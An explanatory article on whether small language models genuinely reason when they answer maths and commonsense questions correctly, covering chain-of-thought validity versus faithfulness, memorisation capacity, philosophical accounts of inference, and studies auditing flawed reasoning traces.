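# Do small language models reason when they answer correctly?

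## The question, and the difference between a wrong step and an unfaithful one

A language model is a program that continues text, and a small language model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts, and a computer must hold them in memory to run the model. OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 came in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts, so every version would count as small today. The cut-off is a convention and varies between papers. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts most models below 10 billion as small, because they fit on an ordinary consumer device and respond fast enough for one user. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025)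 at roughly 4 billion. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can then learn the layout of a good worked solution, regardless of what else it learns.

Small models now get many school-level maths problems right and usually show their working, but the working is often wrong or seems to have had no part in producing the answer. Some researchers conclude that these models do not reason. Others reply that a bad written explanation is weak evidence about the computation behind it.

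Part of the difficulty lies in how a model produces text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Højer (2025) points out in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that if the software always picks the most likely token, and "sat" is the most likely token after "The cat", then the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" lead to the same sentence. The model carries nothing over from one token to the next except what it could recompute from the text.

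Written steps can affect the answer because once a model has written "8 + 4", that text is part of the input for whatever it writes next. But the original question is still part of the input too, so the model may get its answer straight from the question and write steps that have no effect on it.

The steps a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought, or trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that eight worked examples in the prompt were enough to produce such chains, and that the chains helped very large models a great deal. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the 8-billion version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models at the time wrote what the researchers called "fluent but illogical" chains. Small models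 have since improved. Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion parameters, answered 86.5% of GSM8K questions correctly when Jia and Mu (2026) tested it for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

The steps help, but it is less obvious why. Wei and colleagues replaced them with a row of dots, which gives a model the extra tokens without the content. Their 137-billion-parameter model solved 14.3% of GSM8K problems with real steps, 6.4% with dots and 6.5% with neither. The content seems to have mattered, at least for this large model. The researchers still left open whether the network was "reasoning".

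Benchmarks could not settle whether small language models reason. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built GSM8K from 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps, and judged each solution only by its final number. They acknowledged that some solutions would reach the right number through flawed reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives the practical reason for grading this way: a program could check a final answer but not the chain of reasoning that led to it. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish reasoning performance, which is about outcomes, from reasoning behaviour, which is about how a system reaches them. An accuracy score measures performance, so a sound derivation, a lucky mistake and an answer memorised from the training data all count the same.

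### Fifteen percent of eighty

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked "What is 15% of 80?" The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then "80 × 0.2 = 12", and answers 12.

The answer, 12, is right, but the written step has two errors. The rate should be 0.15, which is the fault Advani points to, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, not 12. The second error makes the case stranger than a plain wrong method, because correct arithmetic on the written step could not have produced 12. The answer came from somewhere else. The network may have worked out 15% of 80 correctly and then written the wrong rate, or "15% of 80 is 12" may have been in the training data, and the text is consistent with both explanations.

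Advani calls such cases "right for the wrong reasons", meaning that a correct final answer follows a chain containing invalid steps, and finds that they account for half or more of the correct answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A valid step is one that is true and follows from what came before. Validity is separate from reliance, which is the degree to which the final answer changes when someone changes the written steps. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, and note that a trace can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect.

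A correct answer can therefore follow four kinds of chain. Before any edits, every chain in the table ends in the right answer, 12.

| | The answer relied on the steps | The answer did not rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | "10% of 80 is 8, 5% is 4, and 8 + 4 = 12." Change the 8 to 9, and the answer becomes 13. | The same steps, word for word. Change the 8 to 9, and the answer is still 12. |
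| **Invalid steps** | "10% of 80 is 9, 5% is 3, and 9 + 3 = 12." Change the 9 to 10, and the answer becomes 13. | "15% is 0.2, and 80 × 0.2 = 12." Change the 0.2 to 0.3, and the answer is still 12. |

The two chains in the top row have identical text, so only the edit can distinguish them. In the bottom row, only the chain on the left is right for the wrong reasons in the everyday sense, because its wrong steps led to the answer, while those in the chain on the right had no effect on it.

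Jia and Mu run this kind of edit on real models. They alter one step of a correct solution, cut the text off there and let the model continue. Sometimes the wrong step leads to a wrong answer. Sometimes the model continues with the original correct working and doesn't mention the change. Sometimes it writes a correction, such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", and reaches the right answer. The right-hand column needs some care because of this last outcome, where the altered step plainly affected what the model wrote next even though the final answer did not change.

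An answer can also rely on some steps in a chain and not on others. In Advani's example, the last line may well be a copy of the 12 in the line above it. Changing that 12 to 16 might make the model answer 16, even if changing the 0.2 has no effect. The answer would then rely on the product but not on the rate.

### One word for two faults

Much of the literature calls both faults "unfaithful". In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) apply the word to any chain with a step that does not follow from the ones before it, even if the final answer is right. *FACT-E* (2026) also counts erroneous intermediate steps as a failure of faithfulness. Both papers use the term to describe validity. Mittal and Arike acknowledge this choice and note that a related benchmark uses the term for agreement between the chain and the model's internal computation.

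That benchmark comes from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, who complain that existing methods often conflate faithfulness with correctness. Their own labels show how hard the two are to separate. They take a model's internal reasoning to be unobservable, so their two annotators relied on signs in the text. Some signs suggested post-hoc rationalisation, in which the written steps justify an answer the model had already reached by other means. The others were gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps, which accounted for about 58% of the chains marked unfaithful. The most common single sign was a skipped step, which is a flaw in the argument but does not show whether the model used the steps it did write.

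Whether the 15% chain is unfaithful depends on the definition. Mittal and Arike would call it unfaithful just from reading it. Under the definition Shen and colleagues start from, we would first need to know how the network got 12. Readers who see a percentage of "unfaithful" chains should check which definition the researchers used. It is clearer to call a wrong step invalid and to keep "faithful" for a chain that reflects what the model used to reach its answer.

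Faithfulness in that stricter sense also requires more than reliance on the text. Jia and Mu say their edits test how tightly the text constrains the answer, which is a separate question from whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. A model could follow an edited step because the step is now part of its input, but still have reached its original answer in a way the chain didn't describe.

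### Stored answers, rules of thumb and procedures

If the written steps did not produce the answer, something else did. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 to study what that might be, and the same example illustrates three candidates.

Memorisation is reproducing an answer stored from the training data. A model trained often enough on the string "226 − 68 = 158" could complete it without subtracting, but that would not help it compute 227 − 68. Nwadike and colleagues include this fragility in their definition, noting that memorised answers typically survive only small changes to the wording. Memorisation is most worrying when the test questions or close copies of them are in the training data, which is called contamination.

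A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works on a limited range of inputs. Nikankin and colleagues describe one neuron, a single unit in the network, that activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range more likely as the answer. This helps with 226 − 68, but it leaves about thirty possible answers, so a model would need other rules to get 158.

An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right result for every input of a given kind. The column subtraction taught in school is one. To find 226 − 68, you borrow and work out 16 − 8 = 8, borrow again and work out 11 − 6 = 5, then bring down the remaining 1 to get 158. The same routine works for numbers of any length, including ones nobody has subtracted before.

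All three give 158, so all three would count as correct on a benchmark. To tell them apart, researchers either change the questions or look inside the network. They have two main tools for looking inside.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, the values its layers compute as it processes a text. If a probe can recover "158" from a layer before the model has written it, the information is present there, but this does not show that the model uses it.

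Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular internal activations to produce its answer. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues run a model on "226 − 68 =", replace one component's activations with those from "21 + 17 =", and measure how much probability shifts from 158 to 38.

Patching also works on written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of look-ups among invented names, such as "the r of X is Y". At the point where a model stated one intermediate name, they substituted the activations from a run in which that step gave a different name. About 77% of the time, a 4-billion-parameter model's final answer switched to the one implied by the substituted name. In the remaining cases, the model had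 stated the step, but its answer did not change as predicted.

### The two positions

The argument that language models don't reason starts from how they work. Højer describes a language model as a mapping from text to probabilities for the next token, fitted to patterns in its training data. Neither the design nor the training goal enforces any rule of logic. On this view, when the output looks like inference, that is because similar text was common in the data.

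Højer makes the idea measurable by comparing a text *x* with a rewording *t*(*x*) that leaves its logic unchanged. A system that followed the logic should give nearly the same next-token probabilities for both, with a gap no larger than some small ε. Language models often change their answers under irrelevant rewordings. Højer adds that even a very small gap would show only that the mapping from text to probabilities is stable.

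Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that readers have no good grounds for taking an "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. The training behind today's long chains of thought typically rewards a model for ending on a correct answer, which doesn't guarantee that the text in between is correct. If the steps are unreliable and the mechanism is pattern matching, a correct answer is no reason to say the model reasoned.

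Those who take the opposing view accept much of this about the traces but draw a different conclusion. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that when models reason, they do so mostly in their sequence of internal states, and that the written chain is a partial and sometimes misleading report of that reasoning. Wang cites evidence that internal states can carry information about whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant steps, and that researchers can improve accuracy by adjusting a few internal features without asking for written steps. Wang allows for exceptions, such as tasks that force the answer to depend on the text and tasks where extra computing time explains most of the gain. Outside those exceptions, a bad chain shows that the report is flawed but doesn't settle whether the model reasoned. Nwadike and colleagues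 prefer to judge models by their traces, but they accept the distinction between reasoning and its report. They give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech limited other people's access to his reasoning without impairing it.

Højer and Wang would presumably explain "80 × 0.2 = 12" differently. For Højer, it would be text that looks like a calculation, with a 12 that the training data made likely after "15% of 80". For Wang, the model could have correctly computed 12 internally and then written 0.2 by mistake.

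## A machine that looks up every answer, and what reasoning requires

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A careful version of that idea defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. Block used "intelligence" to mean "something like the possession of thought or reason", so his argument bears on whether a model that answers correctly is reasoning.

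English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. In the thought experiment, a team of programmers records every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues this way until the hour is up.

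The replies would be as good as the programmers could make them, yet Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a joke, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares it to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once, one as Black and the other as White, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The games would be excellent but would be no evidence of the player's own intelligence.

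Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't require that processing to resemble ours. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So we can't settle whether a small model reasons by counting its right answers or by showing that it works differently from a person.

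*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Block had already considered one objection to that behaviour, that the machine can only handle conversations up to a fixed length, and answered that people have a limit too, since they die. In arithmetic, though, the limits of a table are easy to find. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give you 13 × 12.

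### How large a table a small model could hold

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

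That is a fair reply in an argument about concepts, but it doesn't help with a particular small model, which cannot contain an impossible table. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that language models are not literally Block's machine, partly because they can memorise only so much. Language models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But a table for school arithmetic would be much smaller than one for English conversation, so we should work out how much of it would fit in a small model.

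Take all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. There are 1,000 × 1,000 of them, or a million. Each answer lies between 0 and 1998, and picking out one of 1,999 possibilities takes about 11 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In general, a table with *n* entries and *V* possible answers needs up to

*K* = *n* × log₂ *V*

bits, assuming that the answers follow no pattern that would allow a shorter description. For the million sums, *K* is about 11 million bits.

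*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the capacity of GPT-2-style models by training them on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memorisation. The researchers enlarged the datasets until the amount memorised stopped rising, and found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the million sums would take up about 3 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold some 25 billion bits, enough for more than two thousand tables of that size.

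The table below extends the calculation to longer sums of numbers from 0 to 999.

| Numbers to add | Entries | Bits needed | Compared with the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 11 million | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1 billion | 11.5 billion | 46% |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 12 trillion | 475 times |
| 9 | 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | about 5 × 10^17 times |

The last row is an eight-step sum, as long as the longest GSM8K problems.

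These figures are rough. Morris and colleagues measured models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying their result to 7 billion is a long extrapolation. Other estimates are lower: *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits alongside the 3.6, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits in tiny networks. A real model also needs its parameters for everything else it does, and it could only store the sums if its training data contained them. Under all of these estimates, the two-number table would fit easily and the four-number table would not fit, so only the three-number table is in doubt.

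The length of the problem matters more here than the size of the model. A model with 700 billion parameters can store a hundred times as much as one with 7 billion, but each extra number in the problem makes the table a thousand times longer. The table for four-number problems would need about 3.3 trillion parameters.

Suppose a small model gets nearly all randomly chosen four-number sums right. It cannot be looking up whole problems, but it may still be looking up parts of them. A child doing column addition recalls single-digit sums such as 8 + 6 from memory, yet column addition is still an algorithm. Similarly, a model that writes out its working can turn a four-number sum into three two-number sums, each of which would fit in a table. A table of single steps doesn't contain the order in which to look them up, so the model must get that order some other way.

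The estimate also doesn't rule out stored answers to a particular test. If each answer to GSM8K's 8,500 problems takes 20 bits, enough to pick out one number in a million, all the answers together take 170,000 bits, which fit in fewer than 50,000 parameters. Only evidence about how models were trained can settle whether they have memorised test questions.

### Whether smallness favours computation

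A model with enough capacity to store a table of answers may still not learn one. Song and Ye studied this with division on a clock face with a prime number of hours. On a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, and subtracting a full turn of 7 leaves 3. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on half of the possible questions for a given clock and tested them on the other half.

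With 113 hours, the training half has 6,328 questions. By the formula above, storing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. The smallest networks that got almost everything right, including the questions held back for testing, had slightly fewer parameters than that, so they must have learned something more compact than a table. Somewhat larger networks had enough room to memorise the training answers, but they too learned to answer the unseen questions without any delay. Only still larger networks consistently memorised first and generalised later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

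Song and Ye explain this as a race between two kinds of learning. To time memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, and found that the number of passes through the data was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 *f*)

where *f* is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. If the answers would fill a tenth of the capacity, memorising them takes about 37 passes. If they would fill half, it takes about 3,100. Larger networks also learn the general solution faster, but the gain is less steep, so beyond a certain size memorisation gets there first. The point where the two times cross predicted very well which clocks would need larger networks before grokking began, though it put the size itself about 48% too high.

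So smallness does favour a general solution, provided the model is small relative to its training data. A 7-billion-parameter model has far more capacity than it needs to store a table of two-number sums, but far too little to store all the text it trains on. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes. Text compresses well, so the two sizes aren't quite comparable, but most of that text clearly won't fit. In Morris and colleagues' own experiments with real text, models memorised until they were full and then began to generalise. Song and Ye's networks could generalise well before they were full. In either case, a few frequently repeated strings, such as popular test questions, could still be worth memorising.

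A network can also start by memorising answers and later learn to compute them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) responds to the objection that language models merely memorise by citing a network that learned addition on a clock face. The network first memorised the training sums, then learned a general algorithm, and finally lost the parts it had used for memorising.

The storage estimate doesn't distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics, because heuristics are compact too. Block suggested that a smaller version of his machine might combine a few stored conversations with a bag of tricks. Millière and Buckner describe something similar in a network trained on records of Othello games. The network tracked the state of the board, and changing its internal record of a square changed which moves it predicted. But later studies suggested that it did this through many local rules,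 some of which conflicted, rather than one consistent procedure.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

If a table isn't enough for reasoning, something else is required, and there is little agreement on what. The most demanding accounts treat reasoning as something a thinker does with beliefs. Millière and Buckner cite the "Taking Condition" from the philosopher Paul Boghossian's essay *What Is Inference?*, under which a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to justify it. If someone believes that it is raining, and a bump on the head then makes them believe that the streets are wet, they have not inferred the second belief from the first. By this condition, a model that writes "10% of 80 is 8, 5% is 4" and then "15% is 12" has inferred the last fact only if it treats the first two as reasons for it.

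In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, the tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles adds a fourth, that if all three are true then the conclusion is true, and so on without end. Boghossian's condition has the same problem if taking the premises to support the conclusion is just one more belief. The thinker still needs to get from the premises and this belief to the conclusion, and that step requires another taking.

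One way out is to treat the taking as following a rule rather than holding a belief. This makes the condition easier for a machine to meet, since a network might well have a stable disposition to move from premises of a certain form to the right conclusion. Some philosophers therefore require more than a disposition. Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?* (2024), uses three conditions from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot: a rule-follower must act in a social environment, have a history of training, and treat the rule as a standard of correctness. He thinks that language models meet the first two conditions but not the third. He imagines Galileo editing a model trained on medieval texts so that it puts the sun at the centre of the universe. He expects that it would still say the sun revolves around the Earth, because edited models tend not to adjust the beliefs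 that depend on the edited one. This weakness is real and testable, but it may partly reflect how researchers edit models, so it is weak support for his conclusion that language models cannot, in principle, genuinely reason.

The best evidence that a small model meets the taking condition would be an internal state that represents the premises' support for the conclusion separately from the premises themselves, along with a patching experiment in which altering that state stops the model from drawing the conclusion. Even this might not satisfy someone who thinks that taking requires beliefs, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Faithful written steps are neither necessary, since people often draw conclusions silently, nor sufficient, since a model can write "therefore" after any statement.

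Many philosophers think the condition is too strict, because it excludes unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals. Millière and Buckner describe some less strict accounts. Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps that depend on particular content from steps that don't. Producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" depends on the particular words. Getting from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are about. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add that the representations must be built up like sentences and that the rule must be a logical one. Buckner's own account drops both requirements and allows reasoning with maps and similarities, provided that the procedure is general and responds to structure.

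Under Shea's distinction, column subtraction is a general procedure, unlike a table of answers. A small model shows evidence of a general procedure if it uses the same internal components when the subject matter changes, even if it writes out no steps. Millière and Buckner report that language models can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that other parts of the network override it when the conclusion conflicts with stored knowledge. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a general procedure.

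### Judging by performance

Other accounts of reasoning depend much less on a model's internal processes. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) argues that large language models succeed at general reasoning. By this he means that they regularly make reasonably good inferences in many domains, such as causation, other people's goals, and number, and that they do so in a way that goes beyond "pure memorization or its near equivalent". One of his examples is a question about what happens to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. Copying could explain a good answer only if the question and the answer appeared together in the training data, and Rothschild says there isn't enough text in the world for that to happen in general.

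Rothschild's requirement to go beyond memorisation excludes Block's machine. It is also a condition on processing, so his standard isn't purely about behaviour. To meet the standard, a small model would need to do well on fresh questions, and the hard part would be doing so across many subjects. Its written steps would not be assessed. Rothschild is writing about models such as GPT-4, which he says have trouble with the precise reasoning that logic and mathematics require. A small model tuned for school maths might have the opposite problem and be reliable at arithmetic but poor at everything else. It would fail as a general reasoner but could still be reasoning about numbers.

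Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and say that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". They have in mind models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. Such a model imitates a person thinking aloud, builds on its own text, and sometimes corrects its mistakes. If this solves problems or produces new information, Kempt and Lavie count it as a kind of reasoning, even if the model understands nothing. They accept that this reasoning is brittle, because the model lacks common sense and unusual inputs easily cause errors.

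Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as solving problems through "one's own intellectual capacity". Block's machine has only its programmers' capacity, so it does not reason by this definition, even though theirs looks like exactly the view the machine was meant to refute. Their account also requires the model to use what it has written. A small model would meet it if its written steps led it to answers it could not otherwise reach, even if those steps did not faithfully describe anything deeper in the network.

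Kempt and Lavie expect one wrong step to carry through to the output. In the 15% example it doesn't, because the model writes 80 × 0.2 and still gets the correct answer, 12. The simulated reasoning on the page therefore didn't produce that answer. So their account, though generous to models in general, is rather strict about this case.

### Search that stops when it is done

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning by the shape of the computation. A system reasons when it searches through intermediate states for a connection between the question and the answer, choosing each step in light of the last and stopping when it has found what it needs. In symbols, it starts from an input *x* and computes

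*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

and it halts at the first *k* for which a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) succeeds. The choice of each *f* and the number of steps *k* both depend on the results so far.

In a simple number game, you start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 8 takes three steps (4, 2, 1), starting from 6 takes eight (3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1), and starting from 7 takes sixteen. You need the intermediate results to know which rule to apply next and when to stop.

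A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential operations in a single pass (the computation of one token), however hard the question is. Nwadike and colleagues infer that a single pass cannot carry out searches of unlimited length. A model can overcome this limit by writing the steps down, because each pass can build on the results already in the text. In an idealised setting, a transformer that writes *t* tokens before answering can simulate any *t*-step computation.

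In this scheme, two other ways of getting an answer right rank below reasoning. One is memorisation, and the other is what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension, which uses learned associations that survive paraphrase but involves no step-by-step search. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to find people. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the correct option. Practice can turn a reasoning problem into a comprehension problem. Someone who has seen three maths questions of a certain type may have to search for the solution to the fourth, but after ten thousand they can solve the next from habit.

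Nwadike and colleagues class grokking as comprehension, so under their definition a network that has found a general method for clock arithmetic is not reasoning, although *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses such a network to argue that models reason. Similarly, adding two three-digit numbers always involves three columns, and a single pass could do it with a fixed routine. A model could therefore have a perfect algorithm for addition and still not reason in this sense. The definition may be a sensible way to choose what to test, but it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "reasoning".

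To meet the definition, a small model would have to take more steps on harder problems, choose each step based on its interim results, and stop in the right place. Nwadike and colleagues allow that this could happen internally. For long problems, it has to happen through the text, so the answer must depend on what the model writes. They also want the steps to be valid before anyone credits the model with reasoning ability. The steps can be code or symbols as well as sentences.

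### If it is all statistics

Højer would say that language models do statistical inference, which means generalising from a sample of data, and that none of these accounts captures this. Besides the test with reworded prompts, Højer defines one for logical rules. If *y* follows from *x* by some rule, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ after *x*, for some small δ. For instance, after "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", the model should give nearly all the probability to "the match is off". But passing either test would not change Højer's mind. On this view, nothing about a small model, including faithful written steps, could count as evidence that it reasons.

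Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They say that language models can suggest plausible explanations but do not check them against reality, so they do at most half of what a scientist does with a hypothesis.

Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee logical behaviour, but describing a model as a mapping from text to probabilities leaves out everything that happens in between. Block's thought experiment helps show why this matters. Two programs could add two numbers up to 999, one by looking up the answer in a table of a million entries and the other by doing column addition. They would give the same output for every input, so they would be the same mapping. A description that can't distinguish the table from the algorithm can't show that a language model lacks an algorithm. Millière and Buckner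 describe a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

Floridi and colleagues note that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description. A man who wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads seems to dress at random, unless you know about the coin. Similarly, a network could be producing probabilities and also borrowing from the tens column. Researchers have to examine the particular network and task to find out whether it is doing both.

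### Tests for the cases that follow

The accounts disagree about the word, but most of them lead to things that researchers can check in a small model.

1. Does it answer new questions correctly when the set of possible questions is too large to store, or lies outside the range it trained on? A table of whole problems would fail here, but heuristics might pass.
2. Does its answer stay the same when only the names, wording or subject change, and change correctly when a premise changes?
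3. Do the same internal components do the work across different content, and does patching an interim result lead to the answer which that result implies? This is the most direct evidence for a general procedure, and it needs no written steps.
4. Does it take more steps on harder problems and stop when it has the answer? Nwadike and colleagues require this, while most of the other accounts don't.
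5. Does the final answer change when someone edits a written step? Simulated reasoning depends on this, and so does any search too long for a single pass.
6. Are the written steps valid? A failure here counts against the chain, though not necessarily against the computation behind it.

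## Audits of the written steps behind correct answers

Validity is the easiest of these properties to check, because it requires only reading the text. Reading thousands of chains takes a long time, though, so researchers often have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade the steps. Others have used human experts or a theorem prover. The reported figures differ so much that each study's grading method matters.

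### The Reasoning Integrity Score

Advani, who gave the example of 15% of 80, tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, ARC (school science questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Each model answered under four conditions. In the first, it wrote numbered steps and an answer. The other three each added reference text, an instruction to criticise its own reasoning, or an instruction to verify each step before going on. Advani collected about 298 answers for each combination of model, benchmark and condition, or 10,734 traces in total.

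Three judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and the majority decided. The Reasoning Integrity Score of a chain with *n* steps is the average of its step scores:

RIS = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Advani counts a chain as flawed if its score is below 0.8. A chain with one wrong step in four scores 0.75 and is flawed, while a chain with one wrong step in five scores exactly 0.80 and passes. A ten-step chain can pass with two completely wrong steps, but a two-step chain fails if one step is only partly flawed. A chain can therefore contain errors without being counted as flawed, and the same mistake counts for more in a short chain.

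The table gives the share of correct answers whose chains scored below 0.8.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

Advani's main claim, that 50 to 69% of correct answers have flawed reasoning, comes from the bottom row. Qwen has the highest rate. Advani tentatively attributes this to its longer chains, which have more room for errors. But a chain's score is an average over its steps, so extra steps lower it only if they are worse than the rest. They may be, since Advani found that errors tended to come in the second half of a chain.

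Giving the models reference text improved their scores. Advani measures this with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The gain was 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA and about zero on ARC. Asking the models to criticise or verify their own steps lowered the scores slightly on average (−0.14 and −0.15). In what Advani calls "pseudo-reflection", a small model told to review its work writes something that looks like a review and adds new mistakes.

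Reference text probably helps less in practice than in Advani's tests, which used ideal text rather than real search results. For GSM8K and ARC, the text came from a reference breakdown of the problem, so a model could copy good steps from it without reasoning any better.

The study has no larger model for comparison, so it can't show that flawed reasoning chains are a problem specific to small models. It also tests only whether the steps are valid, so it can't show whether the flawed ones affected the answers.

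The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The main text has the three judges and the three-point scale above, and says the models always picked their most likely token. The appendix lists two different judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and says the models sampled their tokens at random. It also has the judges answer yes or no to whether a supplied context "fully and correctly" supports the step. If the appendix describes the real procedure, a correct step that took a different route from the reference could get a "no". The procedure would also favour the models that had received reference text, if the judges were checking against the same text.

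### Expert annotators and a lower figure

*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning traces of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks of commonsense questions, three of them multiple-choice and one (StrategyQA) yes-or-no. Three of the researchers, with PhD-level backgrounds in computer science or linguistics, marked the first wrong step in each trace. They could see the correct answer as they worked. Removing 358 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer left 2,421 traces.

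All three annotators labelled the same 100 traces, and their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss's kappa. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Advani's judges reached 0.657 on 500 steps. But that is agreement among three language models, which could share the same bias, and Advani reports no check of their verdicts against human ones.

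Molfese and colleagues found that 14 to 24% of traces, depending on the benchmark, have a correct answer and a flawed chain. These are percentages of all the annotated traces, including those with wrong answers, which the researchers deliberately sampled in large numbers. On StrategyQA, 24.0% of the 630 traces is about 151. Only 359 traces had the correct answer, so about 42% of the correct answers followed a flawed chain. The same calculation gives 24% for CommonsenseQA, 26% for OpenBookQA, 31% for QASC and about 30% for all four benchmarks together. The 30% is the figure to compare with Advani's 58%.

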